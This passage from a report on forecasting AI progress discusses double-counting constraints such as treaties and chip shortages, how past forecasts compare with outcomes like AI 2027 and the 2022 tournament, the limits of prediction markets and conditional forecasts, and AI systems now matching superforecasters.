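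Newer measures can instead be counted twice. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait on 30 November, 20 days after the starting forecast, so that forecast could not have included it. But the panel's forecast of "any deliberate pacing" covers voluntary measures. Gould and Bostock calculated a 37-day delay for such a wait, and adding that to the panel's delays would double-count it. The same applies to a US–China treaty, which is also a form of deliberate pacing.

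Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters made different assumptions from one another about government action. Anyone adding pacing to one of those older forecasts would first have to find out what that forecaster had assumed.

Technical limits are the easiest of the three constraints to count twice because forecasters often build them into the trend. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) already expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. In 2025, Greenblatt thought that growth in compute would probably start slowing in about four years. Adding the full delay from a chip shortage to either forecast would count part of that slowdown again.

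Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a useful way to judge such cases. Halstead thought that AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment might delay the Automated Coder, but noted that they had already been reducing how much AI helped programmers. The measured trend should therefore already reflect them. The forecast needs a separate adjustment for them only if they improve more slowly than AI's other abilities and start to matter more.

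Halstead also cut the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because its forecast seemed overconfident. A sceptic who then allowed a further 10% chance that the methods never work would get 72%, but might be counting some of the same doubt twice.

If a forecast already includes a constraint, a forecaster can remove it before putting in a new estimate. Call the published probability *P*, the chance of the constraint that it assumes *c*, and the probability of AI arriving by the date despite the constraint *Q*. The probability without the constraint is:

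(*P* − *c* × *Q*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose an expert gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and this includes a 20% chance of a treaty that would lower the probability to 10%. Without a treaty, the expert's forecast must be (50% − 0.2 × 10%) / 0.8, or 60%. Someone who thinks a treaty has a 30% chance should then forecast 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Applying the 30% to the expert's 50% instead would give 38%, which is too low because it counts the expert's own allowance for a treaty a second time.

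## How accurate such forecasts have been

Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Their forecasts of events that might hold it back are mostly untested, because few questions about treaties, pauses or catastrophes have reached their deadlines.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but their forecasts held up well if "six months" was read as six to 18 months. This is a looser test than the others because executives seldom attach probabilities to their predictions.

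| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
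| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts of the two test scores were higher than most other people's but still far too low. Todd gives two reasons. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also failed to see that low scores tend to grow exponentially. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would later double it from 10% to 20%, rather than add two points to reach 12%.

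Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and a set of machine-learning problems, 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test, and seven points too high for a test of fixing software bugs. But the group expected the leading companies' revenue to reach only $16 billion, about half the true figure. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, also forecast revenue much too low, and test scores somewhat too high, according to Planned Obsolescence.

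### The 2022 tournament

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares these answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI's results on particular tests. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

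These four surprises are closer to one error than to four separate ones, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. All four tests depend on how good language models are, and a forecaster who underestimated the models would get all four wrong.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not doubtful about new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about one-thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted.

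Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule that extended the trend.

### Two grades for AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo later compared them with actual progress. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so 20 months of real progress matched 13 months of the scenario. By July, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

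In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and December 2028. The 65% is roughly an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75% in February, so the choice of average matters as much as the extra data did.

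The overall figure also covers predictions that varied widely in accuracy. By mid-2025 the best score on the bug-fixing test had risen 2.5 points, while the scenario predicted 13. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

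Nine months later, in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the last of these measures, the speed-up from AI, had moved five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. So the 2025 scenario was too fast for its first year, but the group's more cautious later forecasts proved too slow within three months.

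The November grade is much less certain than the February grade because it depends on one estimate for one company, while the February grade used many published figures. If the true acceleration were at the low end of METR's range, the five-month lead could disappear.

### What this means for technical limits

Nobody asked these forecasters directly when AI would reach a technical limit. But those who expected progress to slow to its earlier trend were in effect predicting that some obstacle would return, and none had by late 2026. This is evidence against the view that current methods would be exhausted by 2025 or 2026.

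It is much weaker evidence about a shortage of data or money in 2028, because a limit hardly affects test scores until companies reach it. The trend rule that did so well in the tournament has the same weakness. Each year before the limit arrives, the rule will be more accurate than a forecaster who worries about one, but it will be wrong once the limit arrives.

The climate results are a reason not to apply the lesson about test scores to everything AI needs. Hydrogen and carbon capture require expensive plants, as do electricity and chips. Data centres have so far been built faster than Epoch AI projected, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that people always underestimate the pace of construction.

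Sceptics also have a better record on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who defines transformative AI by its economic effects therefore has less reason than someone who defines it by its abilities to move the forecast date earlier.

### Regulation, treaties and pauses

Scored forecasts of AI regulation are rare, and those of treaties and company pauses are rarer still. One of the few clear cases is the Metaculus question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), which opened in October 2023 and resolved "yes" in July 2024. The forecasters finished at 99%, but the European Union had already adopted the law by then, so the final figure mostly shows that they followed the news.

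Late in 2025, forecasters correctly doubted that Congress would pass a broad AI law by the end of the year, but this was easy to predict with only weeks left. The bets on company pauses whose deadlines have passed seem to have resolved "no". The Metaculus questions about a US–China treaty run until 2030 or later.

A handful of results can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one person gives every proposed restriction a 10% chance of being adopted and another gives each 20%. Each time a restriction isn't adopted, the evidence favours the first person by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. It would take 26 unrelated proposals, none of them adopted, to reach 20 to 1. Metaculus' *Regulation of AI* (2023) has 70 questions, mostly about near-term American policy, so it could eventually test forecasters on domestic rules, though not on treaties.

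Forecasters can also look accurate by doubting change. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, about 70% of the site's yes-or-no questions end in "no". Someone who always bets against new laws will have a good record until governments start passing them.

In the 2025 survey, forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The actual figure was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%. People who follow AI closely may therefore expect the public to become alarmed sooner than it does, and so overestimate the chance of early regulation. But this was a single question, and it came before the incidents of 2026.

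### From one year to several decades

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because participants wait too long to learn whether they were right and because good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. Sempere (2023) likewise considers excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. Forecasters who answer a hundred short-term questions a year can learn which habits work and drop the others, but they cannot get this practice from questions about wars or treaties in the 2040s.

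Some of those habits may even make long-range forecasts worse. Good short-range forecasters, for example, give a lot of weight to the status quo. If "nothing will change" is right in 95% of years, it is right for a whole 25-year period only 28% of the time.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to judge, because even the final outcome is weak evidence of who was right. The nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. If none occurs by then, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.95, or 1.04.

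The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the participants who were most accurate on the 38 answered questions shared a view of the long-run risks. They didn't, and the correlations were all close to zero. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A forecaster's recent scores are therefore a poor reason to prefer their opinion about 2050.

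More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. It should be one of the better tests so far of forecasts made eight years ahead.

### Where markets go wrong

Prediction markets avoid some of these problems by letting anyone with better information profit from it. But a bet on a distant event ties up money for years. Suppose a treaty by 2040 really has a 5% chance, the market price is 10 cents, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A trader who buys "no" for 90 cents can expect 95 cents back on average after 14 years, a gain of less than 6%. The savings account would pay 73% over the same period. Hardly anyone will bother to correct the price, so unlikely events far in the future can stay overpriced. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying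 interest on money held in bets.

Prediction markets can understate the chance of a catastrophe, because money may be worth less to the winners afterward. Suppose nuclear war has a 10% chance, but a dollar after the war would be worth only a tenth as much to the winner. A "yes" share is then worth about one cent today and a "no" share about 90 cents, so traders who reason this way would push the price down to about 1%. Some people might treat bets on transformative AI the same way, if they expect it to make everyone rich or kill everyone.

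Long-range markets also attract few traders, so one person with a strong opinion can set the price. That price may then last for months, because correcting it would earn too little to be worth anyone's time.

Finally, people may disagree about what happened. Alexander complains that answers on prediction sites often depend on tricks in the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding between yes and no. Careful question writers have trouble too. Metaculus canceled 30 of the 327 questions (9%) in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, although all were about events at most a few months away. The 2025 survey lost a question when OpenAI stopped rating its models' persuasiveness. A treaty question that runs until 2040 depends on governments, companies and definitions that could all change before then.

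### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

Many of the most useful forecasts about constraints are conditional. For example, a panel might give TED-AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 if Congress caps research compute and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Only one of these conditions will occur, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. The 20-point difference between them, which is what a lawmaker would want to know, can't be scored in either case.

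Conditional forecasts are harder to evaluate when the condition is unlikely, because a forecast counts only if its condition is met. If each condition has a 10% chance, a scorer needs about 500 forecasts to get 50 that count. Markets also have to refund everyone's money when the condition isn't met, and Alexander notes that this is one reason they have been slow to offer conditional questions.

Even a perfectly accurate pair of conditional forecasts can mislead readers about a treaty's effect. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a treaty would halve the chance of TED-AI by 2030 in either case.

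| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of TED-AI by 2030 without a treaty | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of TED-AI by 2030 with a treaty | 40% | 10% |

On average, the treaty lowers the chance of TED-AI from 50% to 25%. But governments mostly sign it when progress is fast, so a correct forecast is 34% conditional on a treaty and 44% conditional on no treaty. The treaty therefore appears to lower the chance by only 10 points.

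As a possible remedy, Alexander describes forecasting many combinations of circumstances separately and then comparing cases that differ only in the treaty. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which AI could work through, though no human panel would.

### AI as a forecaster

AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. One, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction sites. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the institute's trend had pointed to parity in about November 2026, so AI progress was slightly faster than forecast.

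Metaculus runs a separate contest between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the humans won easily, in effect giving the outcomes that occurred about 22% more probability than the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by that summer the gap was about 0.3%, far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the open Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) compares these placings to exhibition results because the contest isn't a strict head-to-head test.

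Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the newest AI with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price they were shown. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so this doesn't show that AI forecasts less accurately than humans. The Metaculus results are better evidence of parity because they compare AI with fresh human forecasts on the same questions.

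Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around November 2025 and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to for a November 2026 piece thought AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters. They expected better measurements in a few months.

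The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can replay the same game many times and change one decision to see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real treaty. Skill at the game may not carry over to real politics, but the tests could show how much less accurate AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

AI forecasters have also shared human forecasters' weakness at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September. Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, publishes forecasts of which plan in *AI 2040* will come closest to what happens. Nobody will be able to score those forecasts for many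 years.
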